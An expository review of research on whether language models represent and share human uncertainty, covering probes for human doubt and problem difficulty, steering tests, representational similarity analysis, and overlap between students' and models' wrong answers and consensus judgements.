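As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network represents every token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them, called activations. To look for information about human doubt, researchers typically take the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. A linear probe predicts the human figure from them as a weighted sum:

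prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here each h is an activation and each w is a weight. The weights and the constant b minimise the squared error on a set of training questions. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, and a constant of 0.3, the predicted normalised entropy is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training the probe does not change the model.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training questions perfectly even if the human figures are random numbers. Researchers therefore test it on questions left out of its training. In 10-fold cross-validation, they divide the questions into ten parts, train the probe on nine, use it to predict the human figures for the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part once.

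A probe's good score on new questions still needs to be compared with a baseline. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a control task that gives each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For human doubt, a text-only baseline matters more. The activations depend on the wording of the question, so a flexible enough probe can recover anything that follows from the wording, whether or not the model has done anything interesting with it. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both comparisons, and its text-only baseline is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface text. It also notes that a failed probe proves little, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

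### Human doubt on the Coane questions

In May 2026 Moore and colleagues trained probes on the 421 general-knowledge questions in the Coane set, with a separate probe for every layer of each model. They trained the probes to predict the entropy of people's answers, people's average response time, and their average response time when they answered correctly. They used tenfold cross-validation to measure how well each probe's predictions correlated with the human figures.

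In nearly every model, the best probe predicted human entropy considerably better than any measure taken from the output. The gap was largest for Gemma 2 9B, where the probe's correlation with human entropy was about 0.6 and the best output measure's was 0.32. The probe therefore accounted for about 36 percent of the variance in human entropy, compared with 10 percent for the output measure.

Some of this gap comes from the method. Moore and colleagues report the best layer for each model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For a correlation of 0.6 on 421 questions, sampling error is about 0.03. Choosing among roughly 40 equally good layers would therefore add about 0.07 if their errors were independent, but it adds less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. Selection also raises the output figure, which is the best of more than a dozen measures. The two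 figures are slightly hard to compare because the team used Pearson's correlation for the probes and Spearman's for the outputs.

A bigger problem is that only the probes were trained on people's answers. Each probe was trained on the human entropies of about 379 questions before it predicted the rest. A fairer comparison would also train a regression on the output measures. When Moore and colleagues did this with five such measures on the Pew questions, the correlation on held-out questions was about 0.5. The gap for Gemma is therefore weak evidence that the model has human-like doubt that does not show in its answers.

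Moore and colleagues also report no text-only baseline. The older adults who answered the Coane questions may have disagreed more about some subjects than others, and a probe that picked up only the subject of a question would then do fairly well. The correlation with human entropy rose with depth and became clearly the strongest around the middle layers, but this doesn't rule out simple cues in the wording. The last token of these prompts is nearly the same for every question, and information from the rest of the prompt takes several layers to reach that position, so even a cue as simple as the subject could be missing there in the early layers.

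Response time was harder to read from the activations than entropy, and its correlation stayed fairly flat across layers. Moore and colleagues suggest that models may resemble groups of people more than individuals, which is plausible because a model learns from text by many writers. A simpler explanation is that response time is a worse measure of doubt than entropy. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on finding the best explanation for a set of facts, item length alone correlated at 0.669 with how long people took. If response times on the Coane questions also include a lot of reading time, a probe that predicts them is partly detecting question length.

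### The difficulty of competition mathematics

Researchers have studied human difficulty in more depth than human doubt, mostly with problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which have results from large numbers of students. Difficulty is only a stand-in for doubt, because a problem can be hard without leaving people unsure. But the same two claims apply to difficulty, and the experiments on it have better controls.

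Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using 500 problems from each of three sets. The best correlation between a probe's predictions and difficulty for students on the AMC problems was 0.88. For Codeforces programming problems, also rated from human results, it was 0.81. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems rated from language models' results, it was 0.58. They conclude that models encode how hard problems are for humans better than how hard they are for models. This comparison can't establish that, because the sets also differ in content and probably in how widely their difficulty varies.

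Model size made little difference. The lowest AMC correlation in the collection was 0.82, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the highest came from one with 70 billion. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect correlation and estimated that a model ten times larger closes only about a tenth of it. A half-billion-parameter model is unlikely to solve many of the harder competition problems. If its activations rank them nearly as well as those of a model 140 times its size, the ranking probably doesn't come from working through the problems and getting stuck where students do. It could come from recognising the kind of problem, or just from the wording.

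Lugoloobi and Russell had no text-only baseline, and they picked the best layer and token position for each model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) corrected both faults in a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained the probes and chose their settings on 800 AMC problems, then tested each chosen probe once on another 2,975. They compared it with two regressions, one on word counts with rare words weighted more heavily and one on problem length alone. They also trained probes to predict how often the model would solve each problem. The models included GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The figures are rank correlations.

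| Model | Difficulty for students, from activations | Difficulty for students, from word counts | Difficulty for students, from length | Model's own success rate, from activations | Model's own success rate, from word counts | Model's own success rate, from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
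| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For the smaller Qwen model, word counts alone explain about 52 percent of the variance in the difficulty ranking, compared with 72 percent for the activations. Most of what the probe recovers can therefore be recovered without using the meaning of any word, perhaps because words like "logarithm" tend to appear in harder problems. The remaining 20 points are evidence for the weak claim, but word counts ignore word order, and a text encoder trained on the same problems might close some of the gap.

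The last three columns show that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students and is harder to read with a probe. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its accuracy on the AMC problems (by majority vote over five attempts) rose from 60 to 84 percent, while the correlation between the probe's predictions of the model's success and difficulty for students weakened from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Difficulty for students stayed as readable as before, at 0.83 or 0.84. The probe for the model's success also predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, at every level of effort.

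Part of the decline is probably noise. With five attempts per problem, a success rate can take just six values, and at high effort the model solves so many problems every time that little variation is left to predict. But the activations clearly carry two different rankings, one that fits what students find hard and another that fits what the model gets wrong, and the second moves away from the first as the model improves. The weak claim predicts this, but the strong claim is harder to reconcile with it, because a model that struggled for the same reasons as students should have one ranking that fits both.

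Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at greater length on problems that students found hard, including ones it could solve reliably, and that this relation grew stronger with more reasoning effort. They conclude that length reflects human difficulty and not the model's uncertainty about its own success. Their data don't quite support the claim about uncertainty, because length also went with a lower success rate, and that relation grew stronger with effort too, as one would expect if the model wrote more when it was uncertain. To separate the two explanations, they would need to compare problems that the model solves equally often but that students find easier or harder.

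### Translation, topic and length

Probes trained on problems in one language also work in others, which suggests that they don't rely on particular words. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages. They trained probes in one language and tested them in another, on problems the probes had not seen in any language. Depending on the model, the average correlation was 0.76 to 0.78 across languages and 0.80 to 0.85 within one. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer between languages worked best around the middle of the network, while the best results within a language came from layers near the end.

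This is good evidence against an explanation based on a list of English cue words. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on other surface features, because translation, even into Swahili, preserves a problem's topic, such as geometry, and leaves numbers, formulas and equations almost unchanged.

Topic matters a great deal. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a different collection of mathematics problems, with difficulty ratings that they treat as human judgements. The correlations were again high, at 0.82 to 0.87 for three models. When the team controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's entropy at the first token of its answer, the correlations fell to 0.43 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen. Lee and colleagues stress that all three are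 still positive, but a partial correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 percent of the remaining variance.

They also found that the models' doubt, measured by first-token entropy, correlated with rated difficulty at 0.60 in Qwen, 0.39 in the distilled model and 0.18 in Llama. Once they controlled for the probe's prediction, the correlation fell to 0.37 in Qwen and close to zero in the other two.

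### Whether the model uses the information

A probe may pick up something that plays no part in the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already listed, among the method's main limits, the question of which causal claims a probe can support.

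*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data in which a linguistic feature, such as tense, did not help with the task. Probes recovered the feature about equally well from both. A model can therefore encode human doubt without using it to choose an answer.

Researchers usually find this out by steering. They add a multiple of the direction the probe found to the model's activations while it is working, and see whether the output changes. Lugoloobi and Russell steered one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 500 mathematics problems. Steering it towards "easy" raised its accuracy, shortened its answers and led it to write more code. Steering it towards "hard" mostly lowered its accuracy.

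This suggests that the model uses the difficulty signal, but steering may instead have helped by stopping the model from repeating itself. In the example Lugoloobi and Russell print, the unsteered model repeats one fragment of a word until it reaches the length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" solves the problem. If many of the gains came from breaking such loops, steering in some other direction might have worked as well, and they report no test of random directions. They measured accuracy and length, but not how the model's probabilities were spread.

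Lee and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They found heads in the final layer that seemed to respond to easy or hard problems, then weakened one group and doubled the output of the other. As expected, the probe's difficulty estimate shifted. That is nearly circular, since they had chosen the heads for their effect on that probe, so they repeated the test with new probes and random heads. The results are mixed:

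- In the distilled reasoning model, making hard problems look easier lowered the estimate by 0.65, against 0.07 for random heads.
- In Llama the same intervention lowered it by 0.27, while random heads had almost no effect.
- In Qwen it lowered the estimate by 0.14, and random heads lowered it by 0.37.
- In the opposite direction only the distilled model responded clearly, by 0.38, but other heads with similarly large activations raised its estimate by 0.83.

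Lee and colleagues are too generous when they describe the controls as much weaker than the chosen heads or opposite in effect. The intervention also made some models' answers longer and others' shorter.

A more careful test of steering found no effect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) estimated problem difficulty from the results of 32 models. For programming problems, these estimates correlated at 0.55 with Codeforces ratings. The researchers measured how directly a reasoning model's activations travel from the start of its reasoning to the end. After correction for length, the paths were more direct on harder programming problems. Steering along the difficulty direction affected this relation no more than steering along random directions did, and the length of the reasoning changed by no more than 5 percent.

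Gjølbye and colleagues also erased the difficulty information from the recorded activations, which left the relation unchanged to three decimal places. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they removed only a few directions out of 3,584, which would hardly alter the shape of a path whatever those directions encoded. The steering result is stronger evidence, though it comes from one model and concerns difficulty for models, not people.

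*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its probes could detect whether a model's answer would depend on its written reasoning, but steering along the same directions didn't reliably change that dependence. The paper calls the directions "readouts rather than controls", a description that also fits the evidence on human difficulty fairly well.

Steering can work, however, when the signal is the model's own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), changing the activations linked to confidence changed how often the model declined to answer. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67 percent of the effect, and a change in the model's policy for declining accounted for 26 percent. No comparable experiment exists for human doubt, though Moore and colleagues mention manipulating the signal as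 future work.

### Similar effort from different processes

Similar behaviour is a poor guide to how doubt arises, which is what the strong claim is about. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises a parallel debate about reasoning models that shows why. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was longer on problems that took people longer. The average correlation within a task was 0.57, and the correlation across the averages of seven tasks was 0.97. Marin Dujmović objected that a bird and a car can have correlated profiles of behaviour without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a match at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models spend effort in proportion to what a problem demands but needn't take the same steps. That reply gives up the strong claim and comes close to the second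 view, in which the features of the question explain the similarity.

Hu and Wang looked for finer similarities. People took reliably longer on additions that involve a carry than on those without one when the problems were in numerals, but not when they were in words. The larger of their two models, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning. Such details are better evidence for a shared process than an overall correlation, because a crude measure of difficulty wouldn't predict them. But an effect significant in one format and not in the other may still be about the same size in both, and the human test statistics (−2.80 and −1.13) don't rule this out.

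They also cite an experiment with smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger ones. The smaller models' reasoning had the same form, but it correlated with human response times at 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the stronger models. Long reasoning alone evidently doesn't produce the match.

The clearest sign that people and models process questions differently comes from comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Both people and reasoning models take longer on harder questions. But when Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, held the question fixed, models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong. Uncertainty alignment is a correlation across questions, so it can't detect this difference. People and models could be unsure about the same questions but process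 them quite differently.

### Comparing the representations themselves

None of the probe experiments measured a human representation. They compared a model's activations with one number per question, such as the entropy of people's answers or how difficult the question was for students. Because such a number measures the amount of doubt but not the considerations behind it, even a perfect probe would support only the weak claim.

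Neuroscientists compare two representations with a method called representational similarity analysis. They can't match a brain's activity to a model's activations directly, because the two have different kinds and numbers of units. Instead, they show both the same items, measure how similar each pair of items is within each system, and correlate the two tables of similarities. For people, the similarities can come from brain scans or ratings. Fifty questions make 1,225 pairs, which is manageable, but the full Coane set would make 88,410.

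A strong correlation between the tables would help the strong claim, but less than one might hope. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that representation and function can come apart in both directions. They studied networks with two layers of weights,

output = W₂W₁x

where x is the input and W₁x is the internal representation. If Q is any matrix with an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The internal representation changes, though, and the similarities usually change with it.

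Suppose a network represents one question as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is zero, so they look unrelated. If Q triples the first number in each, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their similarity is now 0.8, but the network still gives exactly the same answers. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made a network's internal representations of a set of items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

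The method can still be useful, because Braun and colleagues also found that a network must use a representation that reflects the task if it has to tolerate random disturbances in its weights. Having to tolerate noisy inputs or do well on new data doesn't force it to do so. Brains presumably have to cope with unreliable connections, so their representations may reflect their tasks. It is uncertain whether the same applies to language models. The proofs cover only simple linear networks, and the evidence for more complicated ones comes from simulations.

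Similarity scores can mislead even when two networks do the same job. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks trained to report different pairs of features. Networks trained on the same tasks should have scored as most similar, but the scores also depended heavily on which features the networks represented more strongly. Simple features had an advantage even when the networks computed complex ones just as well. Symmetries in the set of test items can also distort the comparison, according to *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026).

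### The missing top answers

The weak claim has better support than the strong one, but it doesn't explain why models and people choose different answers. If a model has stored how people's answers are spread over the options, it has also stored which option is most popular. A model that reproduced this distribution would match people's doubt perfectly and always choose their most common answer. But on the Roper polls, the models chose the most common human answer only 27 to 43 percent of the time.

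One possible explanation is that models store how disputed a question is without storing which answer most people favor. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats these as separate abilities and scores each one. If 70 percent of people say yes and a model predicts 30 percent, the model has the amount of disagreement exactly right and the majority wrong. Training could produce this because news articles describe issues as controversial more often than they give the latest poll figures. This explains how a model might hold the information, but not why a model that had learned that a topic is controversial would spread its own answers more widely.

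Ordinary training on text would explain that, because it rewards a model for predicting what the next writer will say. Where writers disagree, the model spreads its probability across their answers. It should therefore reproduce the writers' favourite answer as well as their disagreement, but people who write on the internet are not a random sample of US adults. If writers split 10/60/30 on a question and poll respondents split 60/30/10, a model that copied the writers would match the respondents' entropy and miss their top answer. On this account, the models agree with the writers, and researchers have compared them with the wrong group. But this requires writers and respondents to differ a great deal on well over half of the questions.

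A habit of choosing a particular letter could also hide the stored answer. Suppose the imaginary model that gives half its probability to A on every question divided the other half in proportion to people's answers instead of evenly. It would still always choose A, but its entropy would now depend on how divided people are. Suppose people split 90/7/3 on one question and 40/35/25 on another. If people's favourite answer is B and their second choice is A, the model's entropy is 0.76 nats on the first question and 0.85 on the second. If their favourite is A, the entropies are 0.23 and 0.81. In both cases, the model has higher entropy on the question that divides people more.

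This account is attractive because it relies only on letter bias and some stored knowledge of human answers, both of which researchers have already observed. It is also easy to test. If it is right, averaging over every position of the options would spread the extra probability evenly, and people's favourite would come out on top. If agreement on the Roper questions stayed low after averaging, letter bias could not be the reason.

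Finally, a model may represent the distribution of human answers but not use it when asked for its own opinion. *Speak vs. Know* found that models' estimates of how the public would answer are closer to real survey results than their own token probabilities are. If models have this information but don't use it, that would explain why probes do better than outputs. But information that a model doesn't use can't have caused its output to match human doubt, so this version of the weak claim doesn't explain the original finding.

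### Evidence that would separate the claims

Testing the weak claim requires probes with better controls. On the Coane questions, Moore and colleagues could train a text encoder on the same human entropies and see how much the activations add to its predictions. They could also leave out whole topics during training, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning that people disagree more about, say, opera than about sport.

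Questions written for this test would be more informative still. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" are almost identical in wording, topic and length, but the first probably divides people much more. Across a few hundred such pairs, word counts and topic would barely help predict which question is more divisive. If a probe could still pick it out, that would show the model has knowledge about people. Researchers could also train a probe to predict each option's share of the human answers instead of the entropy alone. If it recovered the most popular answer, the model would have stored which answer people prefer as well as how much they disagree, and researchers would need to explain why the model chooses a different one.

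To test whether this information affects the model's own doubt, researchers could find the direction for human doubt on half of the questions and steer along it on the other half. If it does, the model's choice entropy should rise and fall with the amount of steering. They would also need to steer along random directions of the same length, because strong enough steering in any direction can damage a model and make its choice probabilities more even. An effect from the human-doubt direction alone would supply the step missing from the weak claim. If the entropy didn't change, the probe would have found information that can be read from the model but doesn't affect its doubt.

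Testing the strong claim also requires measurements of people. Researchers could ask people which considerations pull them towards each option in a set of poll questions, and how strongly. They could then look for the same considerations in a model's activations and weaken them one at a time. In the retirement example, weakening the representation of hardship for manual workers should make the model more confident that the retirement age should rise. Removing that consideration from a briefing should have the same effect on people who read it before answering. If the two interventions shifted doubt on the same questions and between the same options, people and models would be unsure for the same reasons.

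## Do people and models waver between the same answers?

People and models can be equally uncertain but divided between different options. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 48/42/6/4. One model splits its probability 42/48/6/4, and another splits it 6/4/48/42. All three distributions have an entropy of 1.01 nats, and neither model's most likely answer is the one most people choose. But the first model puts most of its probability on the two options that divide people, while the second puts most of it on the two that people rarely choose. Overlap with people, measured by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each option, is 94 percent for the first model and 20 percent for the second.

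The three explanations of uncertainty alignment predict different amounts of overlap between the answers that people and models consider. If people and models represent questions in similar ways, similar considerations should draw them to the same wrong options. If features of the question make it hard for both, they should share wrong options only where one distractor is especially tempting, such as a famous city that isn't the capital. If their uncertainty matches because of option counts and habits in choosing letters, the overlap should be no greater than chance. With four options, the chance that both have the same top two is one in six.

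The most useful data come from exams with four options, where researchers can set the right answer aside and compare people and models only on the wrong ones. This removes the agreement that arises because both know the subject. Two-option questions can't show whether people and models waver between the same answers, because anyone who is unsure is torn between the same two.

### Students' errors and models' errors

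Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in mathematics, biology, physics, social sciences, humanities and reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and an average of 60.5 percent answered correctly. The models were from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The team used two formats to measure the probability a model gave each answer. In the letter format, the model was given the question with all four options and assigned a probability to each letter. In the text format, it was given only the question, and the team measured the probability it assigned to the wording of each answer, averaged over tokens so that long answers were not penalised. The team then correlated these probabilities with students' choices among the three wrong options, and counted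 how often a model that answered wrongly chose the students' most common wrong answer.

| Format | Correlation across distractors | Commonest student error chosen, when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.28–0.37 | 49–59% |
| Answer text | 0.13–0.18 | 39–44% |
| Random pick | 0 | 33% |

A correlation across three distractors means almost nothing for a single question, since three points often correlate by chance. But the average over 3,202 questions would rarely fall more than about 0.025 from zero by chance, and even the text results are well outside that range. The results for these exams therefore rule out the chance-level overlap that the measurement view predicts.

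The letter results are harder to interpret than the text results. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter format does better because students also compare the options side by side, which is plausible, but they don't mention shuffling the options. If students and models both favour certain positions, or if exam writers tend to put the best distractor in the same place, some of the letter correlation reflects position. The text format avoids this problem because the model never sees a letter or a list, but in that format a familiar phrase is probable whether or not it is a tempting answer. Rotating the options and repeating the letter analysis would show how much of the gap between the two formats comes from position.

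These models also matched students' ranking of the distractors more closely than the models in the August 2025 poll experiment matched respondents' ranking of answers. Expressed as normalised Kendall distances, the exam results are 0.34 to 0.38 with letters and 0.42 to 0.44 with text, compared with an average of 0.476 on the Roper polls. Some of the exam models were much larger, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the difference.

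Choosing the commonest error half the time sounds impressive next to a random pick, but a fairer comparison is with a student who gets the question wrong. Liu and colleagues don't report that figure, though their "alignment score" allows a rough estimate. The score divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the commonest wrong answer. If students choose the three distractors 30, 20 and 15 percent of the time, a model that picks the second one scores 0.67. The average scores fit a pattern in which the second most common error attracts about 0.66 times as many students as the commonest, and the third about 0.16 times as many. A student who errs would then pick the commonest error about 55 percent of the time:

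1 / (1 + 0.66 + 0.16) = 0.55

This estimate is rough, because each model missed a different set of questions. But it suggests that, in the letter format, a model's mistakes are about as typical as a randomly chosen student's. They are much less typical than they would be if the model had stored the distribution of students' answers and chose the most common wrong answer whenever it missed a question.

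Noise in the human data lowers these figures. Liu and colleagues kept any question that more than 5 percent of students got wrong, so with 50 students, the most common error may be based on as few as three wrong answers.

### Which students a distractor tempts

A larger group of models gave a similar result on reading questions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* compares students' choices on 502 Cambridge reading questions with the answers of 42 models, each run under four prompts. The distractor that most models chose was also the students' most common error on 53.9 percent of the questions, compared with 34.9 percent for a random choice once ties are counted. The rank correlation between students' and models' choices within a question averaged 0.269.

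Some distractors attract only weak students, while others also attract strong students who read too much into the passage. The same analysis therefore correlates choosing each distractor with overall score, separately for students and models. The student and model results correlated with each other at only 0.086. Models as a group choose roughly the same wrong options as students, but the distractors that mainly attract weak students aren't reliably the ones that mainly attract weak models.

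This counts against the strong form of the third view. If people and models chose a distractor for the same reasons, we would expect the choice to become less common in a similar way as ability rises in each group. The result fits the second view better. A distractor that repeats a phrase from the passage could attract both a hurried student and a small model that matches words, even if weaker students and weaker models were not especially likely to choose it. The low figure isn't conclusive, however. People and models rarely choose any single distractor, particularly models that answer more than 90 percent of the questions correctly, so both sets of figures are noisy.

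Even a close match in difficulty can't show whether people and models choose the same wrong answers. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, asked open-weight models to play pupils at four skill levels and answer 631 multiple-choice questions from the US national assessment. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These correlations depend only on whether each answer was right, so they would be the same whichever wrong answers the simulated pupils chose. The models were also imitating pupils rather than answering for themselves, so the results are weak evidence about the models' own doubt.

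No experiment has yet distinguished between the second and third views on distractors. Researchers could predict students' wrong choices from measurable features of the options, such as their length, familiarity and word overlap with the passage, and then test how much a model's probabilities improve the prediction. If the probabilities added nothing, the features would account for the overlap between students' and models' choices. Researchers also need to measure doubt and distractor choices on the same questions. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether models were more uncertain where students disagreed more, and the August 2025 poll questions have no distractors because they have no right answer.

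### Being wrong on the same questions

Most comparisons of errors use error consistency, the κ from *Beyond accuracy*, which measures how much more often two answerers are right or wrong on the same items than expected by chance. It does not account for which wrong option each one chose.

If two answerers are each right on 80 percent of items and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so their expected agreement is 68 percent. If their observed agreement is 76 percent, that is 8 points above the expected figure out of a possible 32, so κ is 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25.

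*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves that when both answerers are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's response, if it responds independently the rest of the time. If it copies on a quarter of the items, the agreement is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68, which is again 0.76.

In this example both answerers are wrong on 8 percent of the items, twice the share expected by chance. κ is 0.25 whether they chose the same distractor on all of those items or on none. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a variant that compares the chosen answers themselves and adjusts the chance level for accuracy. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the distractors, two independent answerers would give the same answer on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3 percent of items. The pair would score 0.31 on this variant if they always made the same mistake and 0.08 if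 they never did.

Ordinary κ is closely tied to difficulty. When a model is compared with one person, or with a group of equally accurate people, *More Accurate, Less Human* gives an equivalent formula:

κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each item, m is 1 if the model is right and 0 if wrong, and p is the share of people who are right. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the model tends to succeed on the items that more people get right. A positive κ therefore shows that the same items tend to be hard for people and the model. We would expect this under the second view as much as under the third, so we can't use κ to choose between them.

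A κ near zero is more informative, because it counts against a shared strategy. High consistency would not prove one, since two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. On images whose texture contradicted their shape, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, *Beyond accuracy* found an average κ of 0.331 between people. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it was 0.068. Between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system, it was 0.711.

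*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that such figures are too noisy for fine comparisons. It resampled data from a well-known benchmark of 52 image models to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals, and every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In the Brain-Score benchmark, which ranks models by their likeness to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models on error consistency could have been the second best. With 400 trials, an interval covers about 0.2 units of κ, roughly the whole difference that earlier work had reported between people and machines. Averaging over many conditions narrows the intervals, and the main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people, still held. The paper recommends at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of about 75 percent.

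Later results still show a gap between models and people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of heavily distorted images, gave κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) applies the measure to language-model agents that answer questions by searching through documents. The agents' overall accuracy was similar to that of the human baseline, but κ between each agent and the human answers was only 0.06 to 0.24. People and models also failed for different reasons. Where only people went wrong, 64 percent of the errors came from misunderstanding what they had read, while the models' own failures came equally often from not finding the right passage. With 500 questions, the κ estimates are imprecise, though clearly low. Searching documents is also very different from choosing among four printed options, and people may have got tired.

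### Agreement at each level of human doubt

Opinion questions have no wrong answers, so there are no errors to compare. The most informative test is to sort the questions by how much people disagree and measure how often the model's answer matches the most common human answer at each level. The best model in the August 2025 poll experiment matched it on 43 percent of questions overall. Very different patterns could produce that average, as an invented example with three equally large groups of questions shows.

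| How people answered | Agreement, first pattern | Agreement, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unanimous | 60% | 43% |
| Clear majority | 40% | 43% |
| Almost evenly split | 29% | 43% |

In the first pattern, many of the different answers are on questions where people had no clear favourite, so the differences matter little. In the second, when people nearly all agree, the model gives a different answer more than half the time. If its uncertainty tracks people's, it will also be fairly confident on many of those questions. People and the model would then disagree confidently, and "shared doubt" would describe the data poorly, however strongly their entropies correlate.

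Moore and colleagues left this test for later work, though they could run it on their existing data. Sorting questions by plain entropy would make agreement appear to rise with consensus even for a model that guessed, because two-option questions are easier to guess and tend to have lower entropy than questions with more options. Researchers should instead sort by normalised entropy and compare the agreement at each level with the chance level for those questions, which is half when there are two options. They should also sort by the model's own uncertainty, because a disagreement is confident only when uncertainty is low for both people and the model.

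The caption experiment by Riedler and colleagues fits the first pattern, because its models matched the majority most often where people were nearly unanimous. The closest large-scale test in language gives a less reassuring result. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two actions. Ten people chose the better action in each. The team then asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario, in free text, and used another model to decide which action each reply recommended.

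On dilemmas that split people evenly, a model's 20 replies still recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time on average. When the team took one reply from each of ten models from different families, agreement among them never fell below 83 percent. Models were quite certain on these scenarios partly because the prompt told them to commit to one action and not to hedge. But it didn't tell them to choose the same action every time, so a model that was undecided could have given different advice on different runs.

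Taubenfeld and colleagues also looked at the scenarios on which at least eight of the ten people agreed. The models agreed with the human choice more often as consensus rose, but some frontier models still recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse. When the human consensus was below 90 percent, they often matched it only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. All the models in the Roper experiment had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their agreement with people may well have been close to chance too.

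In one of the paper's examples of confident disagreement, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

Ten judgements per scenario make the level of consensus uncertain. If the wider population preferred an action by 70 to 30, eight or more out of ten people would still choose it 38 percent of the time. Some answers that appear to depart from a strong norm therefore probably depart from a moderate majority. This uncertainty matters less for unanimous scenarios, and it can't explain why small models did so much worse than large ones on the same scenarios.

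### Images built to divide two models

An experiment with images directly measured agreement at each level of consensus. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes in a picture. The team used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car, and produced 1,008 of them. Each picture was judged by ten of the sixty participants, who chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

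People mostly agreed with one another. Ten people classified each picture, and the majority view of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time. On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Agreement was still between 45.3 and 54.5 percent on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, and it was no better when people said they were certain.

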